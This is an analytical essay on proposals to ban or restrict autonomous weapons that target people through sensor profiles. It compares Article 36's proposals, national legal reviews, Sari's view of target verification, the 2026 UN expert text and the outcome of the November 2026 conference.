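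Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that target people. It joined Amnesty International in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which lists unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability among the dangers. The UN human rights office has warned that without a ban, armed groups and criminals could increasingly acquire such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Criminals would not obey a treaty, but they would have fewer of these weapons to steal or buy if governments and manufacturers did.

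Article 36's main objection to weapons that use a profile to target people is moral. It argues that such a weapon reduces people to data points and kills them because their sensor readings match the profile, which wrongs soldiers as well as civilians. It quotes the Red Cross as saying that "it matters not just if a person is killed or injured but how".

This argument is weaker than it sounds. A gunner who shells a map square also kills people nobody has looked at individually. Supporters of a ban can reply that the gunner chose that square at that moment, but somebody also chose where and when to switch the weapon on. The two cases are hard to tell apart if the weapon covers one trench for ten minutes, but the moral objection is much stronger if it roams a province for a week.

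The practical argument is that no sensor reading reliably distinguishes fighters from civilians or from fighters who have surrendered. Evidence could in theory refute this, so supporters also need the moral argument, which would still apply if sensors became good enough to make these distinctions.

A ban also has a drawback, because it would forbid a weapon even where only soldiers could set it off, such as along a front line that every civilian has left. Autonomous weapons would still kill some people under a ban, since a weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews. Article 36 does not claim otherwise.

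The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent. It prohibits mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. Diplomats then had to deal with anti-vehicle mines whose fuses were so sensitive that a person could set them off. A future treaty would face a harder version of this problem, because an army could make an anti-vehicle weapon attack people by loading a different profile, without altering any of the weapon's parts.

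### Limits short of a ban

Article 36 also lists rules that governments could adopt if they rejected a full ban, though it considers some of them much weaker. Governments could require an army to use fences and guards to keep civilians out of the area where the weapon operates, as an existing treaty does for some minefields. They could also forbid profiles that use signs of age, race or gender, even by accident because of biased training data. Moyes points out that the law of war does not explicitly forbid using such signs to identify combatants in a war between states.

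Another proposed rule would forbid a weapon from changing its target profile during use, because the commander would have judged the legality of a profile the weapon no longer used. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that weapons that learn during operation almost certainly could not pass the tests an army needs to carry out before using them, though they take no position on what should be legal.

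Most governments that favour regulation also want limits on place and time. These do different things. Let *r*₁ be the number of fighters who match the profile per hour and *r*₂ the number of civilians. If the weapon attacks everyone who matches during *t* hours, then

civilians attacked = *r*₂ × *t*

share of attacks that hit civilians = *r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

Suppose one fighter matches the weapon's description every two hours and one civilian every four. Over 12 hours, the weapon attacks six fighters and three civilians. A two-hour limit cuts this to an average of one fighter and 0.5 civilians, but a third of the attacks still hit civilians. Only a change of place or hour can improve that share, such as to a time when farmers are indoors. A short period helps indirectly, because what the commander knew at the start is more likely to still be true at the end.

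Article 36 also proposes that commanders control how many times a weapon can attack. If each attack has a 90% chance of hitting a real fighter, the chance of at least one mistake is 10% for one attack and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) for ten.

### The view that existing law is enough

The United States and several other governments say that the law of war already covers these weapons and that national reviews can stop unlawful ones. American policy doesn't prohibit developing or using them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). At a UN meeting in September 2026, a Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but gave no example.

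The duty of review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the British organisation takes its name. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The US Army is not bound by the Protocol, but its own regulation requires legal reviews.

This position has strengths. Attacks that cannot distinguish fighters from civilians are already illegal, whatever technology they use. A reviewer can also examine a particular weapon in detail, whereas a treaty that takes years to negotiate may describe technology that armies no longer use.

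But reviewers can only apply existing rules, and no treaty states whether a weapon may rewrite its own profile or how well a commander must understand it. Two honest reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Each government also reviews its own weapons, usually after spending a great deal of money on them. Moyes concludes that reviews would be an important way to enforce new rules but cannot replace them.

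### Who verifies the target

Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, asks how anyone can do this when the weapon finds the target after launch. Sari argues that selection involves several choices. In NATO's procedure, staff start with many candidates and narrow them down in stages. The table applies these stages to Harpy, an Israeli flying munition that searches an area for radar signals, compares them with a library of enemy signals, and attacks a radar that matches.

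| Stage | What it settles | With Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Which kinds of target to consider | People decide before launch |
| Development | What each candidate is and what it does | People study the type of radar |
| Validation | Whether an attack would be lawful | People judge the type, and a match then counts as approval of the individual radar |
| Prioritisation | Which targets matter most | People rank the types, though some weapons may have to choose between several matches |
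| Positive identification | Whether this is the approved target | The weapon compares signals |

Even a weapon that chooses its own target performs only the last part of the selection process. Sari thinks weapons in the field cannot yet carry out the whole process because they lack the computing power and access to intelligence that a headquarters has.

He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. Because the duty concerns the actual target, he concludes that nobody can complete it when the weapon is switched on. He says the Red Cross suggests instead that the operator must finish verifying before launch. The disagreement also affects the rule against excessive civilian harm, because an officer can weigh that harm only against the value of a verified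 target.

If Sari is right, the machine, or a person who keeps watching after launch, must do some of the verification. A weapon that targets radars can have little to verify, because someone can establish beforehand that a certain signal comes from an enemy air-defence radar, and the weapon then has to find one. When the targets are people, there is usually no type that a sensor can detect and whose legal status anyone could settle in advance, so the weapon would have to make the legal judgement itself or attack without one.

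A government could argue that the law requires only feasible verification, and that no further verification is feasible after launch. Under that reading, an army could escape the duty to verify targets by choosing weapons that make verification impossible.

### One invented profile

Suppose a weapon guards a valley at night and fires at any warm, upright, human-sized shape that is moving and carrying something long. This description matches a fighter with a rifle, but it also matches the shepherd from the first section, a farmer with a spade, and a fighter who walks forward with his rifle held above his head to surrender. It doesn't match the group's commander, who is at home with his telephone.

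| Proposal | Would it allow this profile? | Whom the weapon could still wrongly kill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on profiles of people | No | Nobody |
| Keeping civilians out | Yes, inside a guarded fence | The surrendering fighter, and anyone who gets past the fence |
| Ban on signs of age, race or gender | Probably | All three |
| Limits on area and duration | Yes, within the limits | All three, but less often |
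| Duty to understand the profile | Yes | All three, unless the commander acts on what he knows |
| Existing law and national review | Depends on the valley and the reviewer | Depends on the conditions the reviewer sets |

Article 36's wording would forbid a profile from using signs of age, including a minimum height set to spare children. A better rule would forbid using such signs to make someone a target but allow them as a reason to hold fire, although adults would then be more exposed than children.

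Existing law may come close to requiring the fence. The advocacy group Article 36 interprets it as allowing weapons that target people, if at all, only where an army has effectively excluded civilians, but governments have not agreed on that interpretation. Under the existing system, a reviewer in one country could approve the profile for a valley where farmers rarely go out at night, while a reviewer in another country rejected it. Only a ban on such profiles, or a person watching who can stop the weapon in time, would protect the man who is surrendering, since neither the fence nor a stricter reviewer would help him.

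### What the UN experts agreed

Negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of governmental experts adopted a list of possible elements for an agreement. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers any system "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator stepping in.

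The text touches on target profiles where it says what this definition excludes. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that a weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular military formation. It meets the definition if they have given it only "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof" and the weapon determines which ones to attack. The weapon in the valley is therefore a lethal autonomous weapon under the text. The definition only determines which weapons the other elements apply to, so meeting it does not make a weapon illegal.

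In den Bosch summarised those elements a few days later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They affirm that the law of war applies, require control and human judgement, and call for measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances, which resembles Article 36's duty to understand the profile. His summary mentioned neither a ban on targeting people nor bias, though the measures to reduce risk might cover bias. The Red Cross had asked in August for the ban to be added to the draft and was still asking in November. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

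Lundgren and Wood consider the definition far too broad. A system that shoots down missiles is "capable of" causing deaths, since debris can fall on houses. They propose a neutral basic definition. Governments would add details to it for a particular purpose, such as whether a weapon attacks people or equipment. A treaty could then ban weapons that attack people without banning missile defences. The experts' text does not make this distinction, and In den Bosch recorded that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose. The Red Cross's phrase "designed or used" would make purpose relevant again, but only for the ban, so the two texts could be compatible.

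### Software that only recommends names

The definition would not cover a program that gives officers a list of names, because the program does not attack anyone and a person decides what to do with the list. Sari makes the same distinction between weapons and decision-support software, whose output always passes through at least one human decision before anyone uses force. He notes that the parts of an autonomous weapon need not be in one device, so the definition would probably cover a recommending program if an army connected it directly to armed drones, with nobody in between.

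A government could therefore keep a system outside the definition by having someone approve each attack, even if that person approves every one after 20 seconds. The text requires human judgement for weapons inside the definition, but a system like Lavender falls outside it, so an officer using one has only the general law of war to follow. National weapons reviews might cover such systems, because they apply to methods of warfare as well as weapons, and a lawyer could argue that choosing targets from a machine's ratings is a method.

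The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) addresses this software separately in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the organisation. The ICRC accepts that officers may use such programs, and the law requires them to consider all available information. But it insists that a person make the legal judgement, and thinks that one program's output alone is unlikely to be enough. It wants users to be able to question a result, compare it with another source, and have time to think.

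It also compares written rules with learned ones. A rule-based program always gives the same answer for the same facts, so users can predict and explain its answers, but nobody can write a rule for facts they did not foresee. A learning program can handle more complicated cases but may fail in ways that testing did not reveal. The ICRC warns that such errors may put some civilians at particular risk, including disabled people and police officers who carry weapons legitimately.

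These recommendations fit the failures in Gaza better than the UN text does, but they are not binding. They are also difficult to enforce, because an investigator can establish whether a person approved an attack much more easily than whether the person really thought about it.

### The November 2026 conference

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text, and finished early on 21 November after talking all night. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they gave the experts two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,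 called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

Nearly 100 countries had pressed for a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal. Turkey had already said in September that it accepted the experts' text only as a technical reference. It said the word "must" in the text created no new duties and that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own existing obligations.

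Supporters of a treaty could pursue it through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October a committee of the Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations, and the Red Cross says 163 states supported the resolution. Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss the subject outside the convention. A treaty made elsewhere could ban profiles of people without the consent of the main military powers, but it would not bind countries that refused to join, as the United States and Russia did with the Mine Ban Treaty.
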